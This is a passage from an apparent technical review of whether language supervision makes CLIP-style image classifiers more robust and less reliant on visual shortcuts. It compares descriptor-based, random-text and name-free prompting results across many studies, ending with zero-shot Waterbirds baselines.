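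The remaining candidate was the distribution of images. The researchers tested it on about 15 million captioned Flickr photographs from the YFCC collection. A CLIP model trained on them reached 37.9% on ImageNet and averaged 19.9% on the shifted tests. They compared it with an ordinary classifier that used no language model. They started from an encoder trained on the same photographs by SimCLR, an image-only method that learns to give two altered versions of a picture similar vectors, and fine-tuned it on the 11% of photographs whose title or description contained the name of exactly one ImageNet class. This classifier reached 35.7% and 18.8%, with about the same effective robustness as CLIP.

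Fang and colleagues conclude that CLIP's robustness comes almost entirely from its training distribution. They argue that language helps indirectly, because people can collect much more varied images when they don't have to label them consistently.

### CLIP against an image-only method

ImageNet-Captions is small, and the best model trained on its captions was not very accurate. In *Data or Language Supervision*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) ran a larger comparison between CLIP and DINO. DINO learns from images alone by relating altered views of the same picture. They trained both from scratch on the same 10 million web images, with the same architecture and number of passes through the data, but gave the captions only to CLIP. They then froze each encoder and fitted a linear classifier to its features for each test dataset.

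| Test | CLIP | DINO |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 65.8% | 66.4% |
| ImageNetV2 (shifted) | 53.0% | 53.5% |
| CIFAR10 | 90.7% | 92.1% |
| CIFAR10.1 (shifted) | 82.8% | 86.0% |
| Bird species | 52.3% | 43.0% |
| Car models | 74.7% | 54.1% |
| Flower species | 78.7% | 80.7% |

CLIP and DINO both lose about 13 points between ImageNet and ImageNetV2. CLIP loses 7.9 points and DINO 6.1 between CIFAR10, a set of small images in ten classes, and its shifted version. So the captions did not improve robustness on these tests. They did help a lot in telling similar birds and cars apart, though not flowers. One possible reason is that web captions often name a car's make and model, which would work much like a detailed label.

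The advantage on birds is relevant here because the bird images in Waterbirds come from the same collection. But that collection shows birds in their usual surroundings in both the training and test sets, so a model could score higher by making better use of plumage, habitat, or both.

Liu and colleagues also looked for pairs of images that were very similar according to one encoder but not the other. CLIP tended to group pictures that showed the same kind of object or contained the same printed text, even when their style or setting differed. DINO responded more to colour and style. This is some evidence that captions make an encoder less sensitive to superficial appearance. But printed text can also be a shortcut, as with the word "stock" on the jaguar photographs that Menon and Vondrick retrieved. When Liu and colleagues built chat models on the two encoders, the one with CLIP scored 7.5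 points higher on questions about text in images, and the two were nearly equal on most other tasks.

Replacing CLIP's loss with a newer one, or its text encoder with a pretrained language model of 7 billion parameters, slightly lowered the chat model's average score. The study used 10 million images, a fortieth of the number used to train the original CLIP, so it can't rule out a larger benefit from language at a larger scale.

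### Unseen styles and unseen combinations

Captions might matter more when a model has to recombine things it learned separately. In *When and How Does CLIP Enable Domain and Compositional Generalization?*, Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2025) tested this by controlling which image styles each model saw. They added clip art, infographics, paintings, quick doodles and sketches to the photographs in ImageNet-Captions, and tested the models on 15 classes, including lions, penguins and pizzas.

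In one setting, the training set left out the test style completely. In another, it included the test style for other classes, so that a model had seen photographs of lions and sketches of other things but never a sketch of a lion. The researchers trained CLIP models and ordinary label-trained classifiers with the same type of image encoder. These are the average accuracies on the 15 classes:

| Test style | Style unseen: CLIP | Style unseen: labels | Combination unseen: CLIP | Combination unseen: labels |
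|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clip art | 27.4% | 30.8% | 27.6% | 25.0% |
| Paintings | 33.8% | 35.7% | 34.6% | 28.6% |
| Doodles | 4.8% | 10.1% | 1.7% | 0.7% |
| Sketches | 30.1% | 27.4% | 28.1% | 22.2% |

On unseen styles, the classifiers were more accurate than CLIP in every case except sketches, though only slightly on infographics (14.5% to 13.6%). On unseen combinations, CLIP was more accurate by 2.6 to 6.0 points, except on doodles, where both models failed. Kempf and colleagues describe CLIP as slightly more robust in general because they also consider accuracy on ordinary images.

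They suggest that the richness of the captions explains CLIP's lead. That is plausible for the Flickr photographs, but the text for the added styles came from templates such as "a sketch of a lion", which don't describe the lion. The two kinds of model were also trained with different optimizers and for different numbers of passes through the data. So the lead is evidence for CLIP's training as a whole, not for the text alone.

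Both kinds of model also used a shortcut. Seeing sketches of some classes in training often made a model worse at recognizing sketches of other classes. Kempf and colleagues suspected that the models had learned to assign any sketch to one of the classes seen as sketches in training, so they replaced those sketches with sketches of things that were not among the possible answers. Accuracy rose from 28.1% to 36.9% for CLIP and from 22.2% to 30.1% for the label-trained classifier. The nearly equal gains suggest that CLIP relied on this shortcut about as much as a model trained without language.

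The variety of images mattered more than the text. Adding the other styles to a training set of photographs raised accuracy on sketches by 10.6 points for CLIP and 12.4 points for the classifier. The two models trained on the more varied set differed by 2.7 points.

Robustness is therefore a weak reason to prefer CLIP over an image-only encoder trained on equally varied pictures. A better reason is that CLIP can compare pictures with text, which DINO can't do without further training. A project that uses CLIP for this purpose should still include a classifier built on an image-only encoder as a baseline.

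### Planted marks on chest X-rays

Unlike these experiments, *Self-Supervision on Images and Text Reduces Reliance on Visual Shortcut Features* (Palepu and Beam, 2022) planted a known visual shortcut in the training images, and it found a large advantage for text. Palepu and Beam used chest X-rays labeled for five findings, such as an enlarged heart, assigned a symbol to each finding, and stamped symbols on 90% of the training images. In nine out of ten stamped images, the symbols matched the findings that were present, and in the rest they matched the findings that were absent.

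One network learned from the labels and another from the radiologists' written reports, using CLIP's method. Palepu and Beam tested both on 234 X-rays from a different collection, with no symbols, with each finding's symbol on the images that had the finding, or with the symbol only on the images that didn't. They measured the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that a model scores a random image with the finding higher than a random image without it. Guessing gives 0.5, and a model that always follows a misleading symbol gets 0. They also fine-tuned both networks on a small set of X-rays without symbols and tested them again.

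| Training with symbols | No symbols | Helpful symbols | Misleading symbols |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labels | 0.872 | 1.000 | 0.001 |
| Reports, without fine-tuning | 0.686 | 0.946 | 0.165 |
| Labels, then fine-tuning | 0.814 | 0.992 | 0.012 |
| Reports, then fine-tuning | 0.804 | 0.897 | 0.648 |

After fine-tuning, the report-trained network depended far less on the symbols than the label-trained one did, with nearly the same accuracy on clean images. This is the best evidence among these studies that text can weaken a visual shortcut. Before fine-tuning, though, the report-trained network also followed the symbols most of the time, and its AUC was 0.165 when they were misleading.

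Two features of the design could explain part of the improvement. For fine-tuning, the report-trained network received a new output layer, while the label-trained network kept one already fitted to the symbols. The fine-tuning images had no symbols, so training on them would have done little to reduce the old layer's response to symbols. Palepu and Beam also trained the report network to match two altered versions of each X-ray, as SimCLR does. Comparison with an image-only network that also received a new output layer would have shown how much of the gain came from the reports.

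The choice of shortcut may also matter, because text may protect a model best from cues that the text leaves out. Palepu and Beam expected the network to ignore visual features that had no counterpart in the text, and a radiologist's report doesn't mention a symbol stamped on the image afterwards. If text does work this way, web captions would give little protection from familiar backgrounds, since captions of bird photographs do mention lakes.

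### Similarity judgments and brain responses

Another line of evidence compares image similarity in models and in people. Researchers use a model's vectors to measure how different each pair of images in a set is. They do the same with people's judgments or patterns of brain activity, then correlate the two lists. A high correlation means the model's similarity structure is like that of people.

In *Representations in vision and language converge in a shared, multidimensional space*, Simkova, Doerig and colleagues (2025) asked 63 people to arrange 100 photographs on a screen so that similar ones lay close together. In separate sessions, the same people arranged sentences describing the photographs. The average arrangements of pictures and sentences correlated at 0.78. The researchers then compared two sets of networks with the same architecture, training images and random seeds. One set had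 learned to predict category labels, and the other to predict the vector that a language model produces for each image's caption. From the fourth layer on, the caption-trained networks matched people's arrangements better.

The training text changed the similarity structure here. But a caption describes more of a scene than a few category labels do, so the gain may come from the extra information rather than from anything special about language.

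Comparisons with brain activity are harder to interpret. *Language modulates vision* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2025) found that, in four sets of brain scans, OpenAI's CLIP explained activity in object-recognition areas that neither a label-trained nor an image-only network could explain. Among 33 stroke patients, the more damage there was to the connection between these areas and a language region, the worse CLIP fitted the patient's brain activity and the better the image-only network did. This suggests that language influences human vision itself. But CLIP was trained on far more images than the other two networks, which were trained only on ImageNet. Chen and colleagues cite an earlier study in which CLIP's advantage shrank when CLIP and the comparison model were trained on the same images.

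Bavaresco, Klarić and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes Linguistic Representations Good Models of High-Level Visual Perception*, went further by using no images as model input. They gave captions of photographs to language models trained only on text. The best of the resulting vectors predicted brain responses to the photographs almost as well as features from vision models did, and matched people's similarity judgments better than any of the image features tested.

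That result also shows why a human-like similarity structure doesn't imply fewer shortcuts. A text model processes no images, so its high score can't reflect which parts of a picture it uses. The measure depends only on which images a model places close together. In ordinary photographs, gulls and ducks are mostly on water and woodpeckers are mostly on trees. A model that used only the background would still place gulls near ducks and far from woodpeckers, as people do.

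The difference would show up only on unusual pictures, which contribute little to the total. A set of 100 images contains 4,950 pairs. If two of the images show a gull in a forest, only 197 pairs, about 4%, include either one. A model could misplace both gulls and still correlate almost as well with people.

People also consider the setting when they judge how similar whole scenes are. They may well judge two pictures of lakes to be similar even if one contains a gull and the other a boat. A model that matches these judgments has to keep information about the background, and a classifier trained on that model can then use the information as a shortcut.

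### Training on human judgments directly

If human-like similarity judgments are useful, developers can train for them without captions. *Aligning machine and human visual representations across abstraction levels* (Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues, 2025) introduces AligNet, a method for doing this. It starts from a dataset in which people saw three pictures and chose the odd one out. The researchers adjusted a large vision model's vectors to predict these choices and used the adjusted model as a teacher. They ran the teacher on many new triplets of ImageNet images, then fine-tuned other models to match its choices and their uncertainty.

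They also collected new human judgments to test the models at different levels of detail. On triplets from broadly different categories, the original models agreed with the majority of people 36% to 57% of the time, compared with 33% for guessing. DINOv2, an image-only model, scored highest, ahead of models trained on both images and text. An image-only model also scored highest on fine distinctions within a category. The models had different training data, so the ranking doesn't isolate the effect of language, but it does show that a model can learn a relatively human-like similarity structure without captions.

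After AligNet training, all the models reached 66% to 69% on the broad categories. Muttenthaler and colleagues also tested two chat models, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Both roughly matched or slightly outperformed the better original vision models, but did worse than the aligned ones.

Alignment also improved accuracy under distribution shift. All the models did better on the BREEDS benchmarks, where the training and test images of a class come from different subgroups. On ImageNet-A, a set of natural photographs that models tend to misclassify, accuracy rose by up to 9.5 points. The model with the largest relative gain had been trained to write captions, so its language training evidently had not provided the same benefit.

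The models may have improved partly because they rely less on superficial cues. Before alignment, one label-trained model placed pictures of lizards close to pictures of plants and fruit with similar textures, colours or backgrounds. After alignment, it placed them closer to other animals. This is more direct evidence about shortcuts than a correlation with brain activity, but BREEDS and ImageNet-A don't isolate a single known cue, so they can't show how much alignment would help models classify the waterbirds on land.

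A fixed similarity structure is also limited because people's judgments depend on the task. *Context Sensitivity Improves Human-Machine Visual Alignment* (Born, Neuhäuser et al., 2026) gives the example of a dog, a horse-drawn cart and a canoe. A model without context picks the dog as the odd one out, since the other two are vehicles. When people see the same pictures next to a deer, they pick the canoe. Born and colleagues trained a model to adjust its similarities to such a context picture, which improved its predictions of people's choices by up to 15%. The models already aligned with AligNet also improved.

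Similarly, a gull in a forest resembles other gulls if the task is about birds and other forests if the task is about places. Born and colleagues use a picture to show the model which comparison matters, but a class description has to specify this in words.

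## Classifying images by matching them to written descriptions

The simplest way to add class descriptions to a classifier is to keep the trained model and change only the text it compares with each image. Menon and Vondrick's method does this, and much of the later work builds on it or questions it. Researchers have since run the two controls the method needs, one with random text and one with only the class name, and found that most of the original gain doesn't depend on what the descriptions mean.

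### The procedure

Menon and Vondrick get their descriptors from GPT-3. They show it one or two example lists and end the prompt with a hyphen so that it continues with a bulleted list. They then attach each descriptor to the class name, as in "lemur, which has a long tail", average CLIP's similarity scores for each class, as in the gull example, and choose the class with the highest average.

If D(c) is the list of descriptors for class c, and φ(d, x) is the similarity between image x and the text for descriptor d, the score is

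s(c, x) = (1 / |D(c)|) Σ φ(d, x), summed over all d in D(c).

Averaging the descriptor scores lets classes have different numbers of descriptors. It also means that a hidden feature doesn't rule a class out. For example, a close-up of a lemur's face can score low for the long tail and still be classified as a lemur because it scores high for the large eyes.

GPT-3 writes the lists without seeing any images, which causes some errors. It described jackfruit partly by taste and smell. For "Vespa", a scooter in ImageNet, it described a wasp, because that is what the word means in Italian. Descriptors raised CLIP's accuracy only when they came from larger language models, and those from small models lowered it. Dictionary definitions worked less well than descriptors. Text from Wiktionary lowered ImageNet accuracy by 1 to 4 points, depending on the CLIP model, and text from WordNet, a lexical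 database, changed it by about a point or less in either direction. Menon and Vondrick suggest that this is because definitions seldom describe appearance. The number of texts may also have contributed, since a class usually has one definition but several descriptors.

### Gains, new classes and edited descriptors

These are the results for ViT-B/32, the smallest CLIP model that Menon and Vondrick tested:

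| Dataset | Bare class name | Name with descriptors |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 58.46% | 62.97% |
| ImageNetV2 | 51.90% | 55.52% |
| Satellite images | 43.84% | 48.94% |
| Food | 79.31% | 83.63% |
| Pets | 79.94% | 83.46% |
| Textures | 41.38% | 44.26% |
| Places | 37.37% | 39.90% |
| Bird species | 51.95% | 52.57% |

Descriptors helped on every dataset, but least on birds, where the gain was between 0.4 and 1.8 points across four model sizes. This is surprising, because bird species differ in features that a descriptor can name, such as bill shape. It is also discouraging for anyone who hopes to fix the Waterbirds problem with descriptors, since the birds in Waterbirds come from the same collection.

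Menon and Vondrick also tested two classes newer than CLIP's training data, Wordle (a word game that became popular in January 2022) and the Ever Given (the ship that blocked the Suez Canal in March 2021). They mixed a few pictures of each into the 50,000 ImageNet validation images and checked how many appeared among the ten best matches for their class. With descriptors, CLIP found them all. With the name alone, it found no pictures of Wordle, returning keyboards instead, and only one picture of the ship, which had its name written on it. The paper gives five pictures per class but reports finding that one ship picture as 10% recall, which would imply ten pictures.

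Random words are very unlikely to have produced this result, so it is good evidence that a descriptor's content can matter when the model has not learned the class's name. But the test covers only two distinctive things and at most about twenty pictures, and most classes in practice have names that CLIP has already learned.

In the third experiment, Menon and Vondrick changed the descriptors by hand. For "wedding", GPT-3 had mostly described Western ceremonies, with a groom in a tuxedo, and CLIP did poorly on non-Western weddings. They collected ten pictures each of West African, Chinese, Japanese and North Indian weddings and wrote a version of the descriptors for each tradition, replacing the tuxedo with a dashiki or a kimono, for example. They then labelled an image a wedding if the original list or any of the four new ones scored higher than every other class. Accuracy on the four groups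 rose substantially.

This shows an advantage of text, since a developer can find a wrong assumption in a list and correct it without retraining the model. But the new rule also gives "wedding" five chances to score highest, while every other class gets one. The test set contained only weddings, so it can't show whether the classifier also started labeling other pictures as weddings. A fair control would give "wedding" five lists of random text.

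### Where the ImageNet gain comes from

Menon and Vondrick's baseline was the bare class name, such as "lemur". CLIP does better with a short sentence around the name, because the texts in its training data were rarely single words. Roth, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Waffling around for Performance*, used the usual sentence as their baseline and then added either descriptors or random text. Combining the two papers splits the gain for ViT-B/32 into its parts:

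| Text for each class | ImageNet accuracy |
|---|---|
| Bare name | 58.46% |
| "A photo of a" and the name | 62.01% |
| The same, with GPT-3 descriptors | 63.12% |
| The same, with random words and characters | 63.31% |

Of the 4.66 points that descriptors appear to add to the bare name, 3.55 come from the words "A photo of a". Descriptors add the other 1.11 points, and random text adds 1.30. The difference between these two gains is within the standard error, about 0.2 points on 50,000 images. The first row comes from a different paper than the others, so small differences in code may affect the split, but not by enough to change the conclusion.

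An appendix to Menon and Vondrick's own paper supports the same conclusion. When they used the 80 prompt templates that CLIP's developers had written for ImageNet, accuracy was 63.37% without descriptors and 63.76% with them. Across the four model sizes, adding descriptors raised accuracy by 0.28 to 0.47 percentage points.

### Random text in place of descriptors

In their first test, Roth and colleagues gave every class in a dataset the same few descriptors, drawn at random from all the GPT-3 descriptors for that dataset. A waffle and a Peking duck might both be described as having "webbed feet", for example. Across eight datasets, plain CLIP averaged 57.34% accuracy, and using each class's own descriptors raised this to 58.56%. The shared random descriptors reached 58.16%, or 58.29% with twice as many. Text that couldn't help distinguish the classes, because it was the same for all of them,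 therefore produced between two thirds and four fifths of the gain.

They then dropped the language model. Their method, WaffleCLIP, completes the sentence "A photo of a waffle, which has ..." with random words, such as "foot loud", or random characters, such as "jmhj, !J#m". The length of the random text is based on the average length of the class names. Each class gets 30 of these texts, and the reported accuracies are averages over seven random draws.

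| Dataset | Plain CLIP | GPT-3 descriptors | Random text |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 62.01% | 63.12% | 63.31% |
| ImageNetV2 | 54.71% | 55.82% | 55.92% |
| Satellite images | 40.78% | 43.29% | 44.31% |
| Food | 82.59% | 82.79% | 83.25% |
| Pets | 85.06% | 86.54% | 85.70% |
| Textures | 43.18% | 43.99% | 43.16% |
| Places | 39.12% | 40.47% | 40.56% |
| Bird species | 51.28% | 52.47% | 52.38% |
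| Average | 57.34% | 58.56% | 58.57% |

Descriptors and random text have practically equal averages. Descriptors were better on pets and textures, and random text was better on satellite images and food. With two other CLIP models, descriptors led slightly, by 0.2 points (69.14% to 68.95%) and 0.6 points (54.77% to 54.20%). The descriptors' meaning may therefore have some effect, but comparing them only with plain CLIP would overstate it several times over.

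On a dataset of car models, GPT-3 descriptors lowered accuracy from 58.54% to 57.08%, while random text raised it slightly. Roth and colleagues suspect that GPT-3 generated much the same generic description for different BMWs, which moved their text vectors too close together. They recommend random text as a check for any later method that queries a language model, and the same check is useful for concept bottleneck models.

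### Why meaningless text helps

Some algebra makes the result less strange. Let u be the image vector and v(c, d) the text vector for class c with descriptor d, all of length 1. With n texts per class, averaging the similarities is the same as comparing the image with the average text vector:

(1/n) Σ u · v(c, d) = u · ((1/n) Σ v(c, d)).

As a rough approximation, suppose that each text vector is a sum of three parts:

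v(c, d) ≈ name(c) + descriptor(d) + quirk(c, d).

The quirk is whatever is peculiar to one exact wording, and averaging over more texts shrinks it. If all classes share the same descriptors, the average descriptor part is the same for every class, so it can't change which class wins, and averaging gives a cleaner estimate of the name. But if each class has its own list, the descriptor part differs between classes and can push the decision towards the right class or a wrong one.

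Real text encoders aren't this tidy, but the approximation fits the other controls that Roth and colleagues ran:

| Descriptors given to each class | ImageNet | Average of eight datasets |
|---|---|---|
| None | 62.01% | 57.34% |
| Its own | 63.12% | 58.56% |
| Its own, with the words shuffled | 62.57% | 57.55% |
| Another class's list | 59.62% | 55.03% |
| A random draw, different for each class | 61.37% | 56.82% |
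| A draw five times as large, different for each class | 62.81% | 58.02% |
| One random draw, the same for all classes | 62.89% | 58.16% |

Giving each class a different random set of descriptors did worse than using no descriptors, because it favoured some classes by accident. Larger sets removed most of this drop in performance because they resemble one another more. Roth and colleagues also added random noise directly to the text vectors, but this never beat plain CLIP, so the benefit depends on varying the wording. The noise result is expected, since noise centred on a vector averages back to the same vector.

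The swapped lists show that the descriptors' content affects CLIP's predictions. Compared with using no descriptors, wrong lists lowered the score by 2.3 points, while correct lists raised it by only 1.2. This is probably because the class name already supplies most of what a correct descriptor could add, whereas a wrong descriptor contradicts the name.

On birds, however, CLIP was about as accurate with another species' descriptors (52.52%) as with the correct ones (52.47%). The small gain on birds therefore came from averaging, and the anatomical details did not measurably help CLIP.

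Roth and colleagues also scored each class by its best-matching descriptor instead of the average over its descriptors. They reasoned that if the meaning mattered, the most fitting descriptor should work well alone. Over eleven datasets, accuracy fell from 56.05% to 54.74%, just below plain CLIP. This is weaker evidence than the experiment with swapped lists, because taking a maximum also discards the benefit of averaging and favours classes with longer lists.

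### What descriptors and category words still add

Methods with equal accuracy can still behave differently. GPT-3 descriptors changed plain CLIP's predicted class on many more images than random text did, correcting some errors and introducing others. This was true even on food and satellite images, where random text was more accurate overall. Roth and colleagues conclude that real descriptors have a different effect from random text, though they attribute the difference partly to another, more structured kind of noise.

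Combining the two kinds of text can also improve accuracy. Random text with a category word, such as "food", averaged 59.47%, and adding GPT-3 descriptors raised this to 60.21%. The largest improvement was on satellite images, from 48.51% to 51.64%, and there was no improvement on bird images.

Of the changes they tested, Roth and colleagues most recommend adding a category word. They ask GPT-3 what the classes in a dataset have in common and put the answer before the class name, as in "A photo of a food: a waffle." In a dataset of pets, this makes clear that "boxer" means a dog. Without descriptors or random text, the category word raised CLIP's average accuracy across the eight datasets from 57.34% to 58.96%, a larger gain than descriptors gave, even though three datasets had no useful category word.

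Roth and colleagues also ran a control for the category words by swapping them between datasets. For pets, "breed" gave 86.73% accuracy and the other words gave between 79.91% and 83.65%, so the meaning clearly mattered. For satellite images, "land use" raised accuracy from 40.78% to 48.86%, but "food" raised it to 47.81%, so most of the gain can't come from telling the model that the pictures show land. For birds, "land use" and "food" both did slightly better than "bird".

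### Removing the class name

All these texts contain the class name. Removing it shows how well CLIP can classify images from a description alone. Qu, Zhuang and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Visual-Semantic Decomposition and Partial Alignment for Document-based Zero-Shot Learning*, using long encyclopedia descriptions, some extended by a language model. In the version without names, they replaced the name in the prompt with "animal", "bird" or "flower".

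| Text | Animals | Birds | Flowers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name only | 92.0% | 54.1% | 66.8% |
| Name and description | 92.2% | 57.6% | 71.0% |
| Description only | 47.2% | 14.1% | 18.2% |

Classifying birds by name alone is almost four times as accurate as classifying them by description alone. The gap might be even larger if the descriptions never included the bird's name, as some do. The text on the brown creeper, for example, repeats "Brown Creeper" several times.

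Other features of the test make CLIP look worse than it is. The descriptions are about 500 words long, but CLIP accepts only 76 tokens (words or pieces of words) at a time. The entry for the brown creeper begins with its tail and bill but soon gives its length, weight and wingspan, which are hard to judge from a photograph.

Qu, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *MADS*, repeated the test with shorter texts. On birds, Menon and Vondrick's descriptors reached 57.1% with the class name and 4.1% without it. CuPL, which asks a language model for whole sentences about each class, fell from 57.2% to 16.1%. On flowers, the descriptors fell from 70.7% to 7.5% and the sentences from 72.5% to 29.4%. So the length limit is not the main problem. Sentences probably do better than short descriptors because they combine several features, whereas a phrase like "webbed feet" fits dozens of species.

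A suitably trained model can evidently use descriptions that are of little use to CLIP. *MADS* also introduces a model trained on 150 bird species to match parts of a description with parts of an image. When tested on those species and 50 new ones, its score fell only from 57.2 to 50.4 when the species names were removed from the descriptions. The score is a harmonic mean of accuracy on the old and new species, so it isn't comparable with CLIP's accuracy, but the size of the fall is still informative.

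CLIP thus identifies birds mostly by associating a species' name with pictures of that species. It learned this association from captions, which often name a bird but seldom describe its bill. This agrees with Gare and colleagues' argument about class names, so a high score for "mallard, which has webbed feet" is little evidence that CLIP detected the feet.

People do much better in this situation. The students in Chopra and colleagues' experiment had only a description of an invented species, but were almost as accurate as their teachers. Their task was to decide whether a creature belonged to one species, which is much easier than choosing among many, but they could clearly find a described feature in a picture.

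### Measuring descriptors without accuracy

If random text can match the accuracy of real descriptors, accuracy is a poor measure of a descriptor's quality. Lin, Zhao and colleagues (2025) propose two other measures in *Beyond Accuracy: Metrics that Uncover What Makes a 'Good' Visual Descriptor*.

The first tests whether descriptors sort images in a sensible way. The researchers remove the class names, pool the descriptors of all classes, and represent each image by its list of similarities to them. They then find the image's k nearest neighbours in this representation and in that of the image-only model DINOv2. The alignment score is the share of neighbours in common:

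alignment = |neighbours by descriptors ∩ neighbours by DINOv2| / k.

If k is 10 and the two sets share four images, the score for that image is 0.4. On two bird datasets and one of everyday objects, random text scored lowest. Menon and Vondrick's descriptors scored higher, and descriptors that the ESCHER algorithm had refined over many rounds scored at least as high as those. So real descriptors contain visual information that random text lacks, even when both give similar accuracy. Class names scored highest of all, which is consistent with the results of removing them.

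The second measure estimates how likely CLIP is to have learned a phrase. For each descriptor, Lin and colleagues find the most similar captions in the training data of an open version of CLIP and average how well those captions match their images. Common phrases scored lower than rare ones, perhaps because common ones such as "animal" are vague. As ESCHER refined its descriptors, this score and accuracy rose together on two of the three datasets.

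Both measures help discard bad descriptors before running a classifier, but neither can detect a shortcut, because a descriptor could score well on both by matching the water around a bird.

### Chat models that read the descriptions

Chat models that accept images can take in much longer text than CLIP, and can compare several descriptions in one prompt. Atabuzzaman, Zhang and Thomas (2025), in *Zero-Shot Fine-Grained Image Classification Using Large Vision-Language Models*, gave such models an image and a set of class descriptions and asked which one fitted best. These are the accuracies when the models saw all the descriptions at once:

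| Model and text | Birds | Dogs | Cars | Aircraft | Food |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, descriptions only | 35.0% | 50.0% | 50.5% | 27.1% | 80.2% |
| GPT-4o, names and descriptions | 70.5% | 74.2% | 80.1% | 77.1% | 90.1% |
| o4-mini, descriptions only | 48.5% | 58.3% | 64.3% | 40.0% | 89.1% |
| o4-mini, names and descriptions | 67.2% | 71.7% | 83.2% | 77.1% | 91.1% |

GPT-4o and o4-mini both did far better from descriptions alone than CLIP had. o4-mini, which reasons before it answers, correctly identified nearly half of the birds from among 200 species. Its accuracy fell 19 points without the names, compared with 36 for GPT-4o. Neither model is current, and newer ones may well have narrowed the gap further.

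Even so, the model may not be matching words with parts of the picture. It could first recognize a red-winged blackbird, then use what it learned from text about the species to pick the description that fits. It would then still be relying on the species' name, even though the prompt doesn't include it. Testing the model on an invented species, or on a picture edited to give the bird the wrong feet, would rule this out.

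Atabuzzaman and colleagues also wrote new descriptions. They had one model describe ten pictures of each class and another combine those descriptions into a sentence. They compared the new descriptions with older ones using Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a small open model that chose among five options at a time. Without class names, the new descriptions raised accuracy from 22.3% to 30.6% on birds and from 50.7% to 63.8% on food. With class names, the gain on birds was smaller, from 50.1% to 53.0%.

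This gain shows that better descriptions work better than worse ones. The researchers didn't test the models with class names only, so they can't say whether either set of descriptions was better than none. The new descriptions also drew on ten labelled pictures per class, so the method is not strictly zero-shot. It is worth checking descriptions written this way for details of the background, since ten pictures of gulls will probably show a lot of water.

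The five-option procedure also lowers the scores for reasons that have little to do with reading. The option chosen in each round is compared with four new ones in the next, so 200 classes take about 50 rounds. A model that is right 99% of the time in each round would keep a correct answer through all 50 only about 61% of the time (0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 0.61).

Elmansoury, Mesabah and colleagues (2025), in *Decomposing Visual Classification*, included a name-only baseline. They asked GPT-4o, Qwen-VL Max and a LLaMA model to choose from a list of class names, then repeated the test with written class descriptions and a caption of the image added to the prompt. The extra text slightly helped LLaMA on CIFAR-10 and did not help in the other comparisons. On German traffic signs, with 43 classes, it made the prompt much longer without a meaningful gain in accuracy. The paper's abstract is more positive about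 descriptions than these results support.

The two studies don't conflict, because they answer different questions. Better descriptions help a model that has to rely on them, especially when the class names are missing. But a model that already knows names like "airplane" and "frog" may gain nothing from having those classes described. Descriptions remain promising for a capable chat model when it doesn't know the class names, much as they do for CLIP with Wordle.

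Elmansoury and colleagues also split the task into a series of questions, beginning with the shape of the sign. When they told GPT-4o which sign it was, it answered 98.2% of these questions correctly, so it had accurate information about what the signs look like. When it answered from the picture, it reached the right sign only about half the time, compared with 66% when it chose directly from the names. Part of this drop occurs because errors accumulate. The longest path had 16 levels, and a model with 96% accuracy per question would get through 16 questions without an error only 52% of the time. Asking about features one by one makes a decision easier to inspect, but misreading a single feature can lead to the wrong sign.

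### Accuracy on shifted images

Menon and Vondrick present their accuracy gain on ImageNetV2 as an improvement under distribution shift, but effective robustness requires higher accuracy on the shifted images than ordinary accuracy would predict. In Roth and colleagues' results, accuracy falls by 7.3 points from ImageNet to ImageNetV2 for both plain CLIP and CLIP with descriptors, and by 7.4 points for CLIP with random text. The text moved the model along the usual line relating ordinary to shifted accuracy, with no sign of moving it above the line.

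Roth and colleagues also tested three larger shifts:

| Text | Art and other renditions | Sketches | Photographs that models often misclassify |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain CLIP | 65.97% | 40.73% | 29.63% |
| GPT-3 descriptors | 65.12% | 41.09% | 29.19% |
| Random text | 67.31% | 42.00% | 31.52% |

Descriptors slightly lowered accuracy on two of the three, while random text raised it on all three. One possible reason is that descriptors written for ordinary photographs fit other images less well. For example, a drawing of a lion may lack the tawny fur that a descriptor mentions, whereas random text doesn't rely on the image having such features.

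None of these tests isolates a known shortcut. The test on wedding pictures comes closest because it measures accuracy separately for groups that differ in a cue the model had relied on, but it has no control and includes no other classes. The tests without class names, the measures of descriptor quality and the two studies of chat models all used ordinary images. None of the studies measured worst-group accuracy or moved an object to a new background.

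The missing test would need only the Waterbirds images, a trained CLIP model and four sets of texts, all containing the class name: the name in varied templates, anatomical descriptors, the same descriptors with the two classes swapped, and random text. If CLIP uses the anatomy, the correct descriptors should narrow the accuracy gap between waterbirds on water and waterbirds on land, and the other three sets shouldn't. The result is hard to predict. Swapping descriptors made no difference among 200 bird species but lowered accuracy on ImageNet, whose classes differ more. Waterbirds also differ more from landbirds than one species of gull does from another.

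## Using text to name a shortcut and remove it

Class descriptions specify what a model should look for, but text can also specify what it should ignore. This may be easier, because a single phrase such as "a water background" applies to every bird in Waterbirds. Some researchers fine-tune CLIP with such phrases. The methods in this section keep its weights fixed and change the prompt, the score or the image vector. Their potential benefit depends on how much CLIP already relies on backgrounds.

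### How much zero-shot CLIP relies on the background

*Perceptual Grouping in Contrastive Vision-Language Models* (2022) gives the zero-shot accuracy of OpenAI's CLIP on all four Waterbirds groups:

| | On water | On land |
|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 88.3% | 70.1% |
| Landbirds | 90.5% | 99.1% |

CLIP's accuracy falls by 18.2 points when waterbirds are moved onto land and by 8.6 points when landbirds are moved onto water. Weighted by the test set's group sizes, its average accuracy is about 91%. CLIP never trained on Waterbirds, so it must have learned this reliance on backgrounds from ordinary web photographs, in which ducks are mostly on water.

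Later papers differ widely on how bad the problem is. Four of them used zero-shot CLIP as a baseline: *Density-Aware Translation of Spurious Correlations in Zero-Shot VLMs* (Hasanebrahimi, Huang and colleagues, 2026), *SAGE* (Ye, Wang and colleagues, 2025), *Quantifying Structure in CLIP Embeddings* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2025), and *Are We Done with Object-Centric Learning?* (Rubinstein, Prabhu and colleagues, 2025). ViT-B/32 is a smaller CLIP image encoder than ViT-L/14.

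| Baseline from | Encoder | Average | Worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hasanebrahimi and colleagues | ViT-B/32 | 68.5% | 41.4% |
| Ye and colleagues | ViT-B/32 | 80.4% | 27.5% |
| Zhao and colleagues | ViT-B/32 | 84.8% | 38.1% |
| Hasanebrahimi and colleagues | ViT-L/14 | 83.7% | 31.9% |
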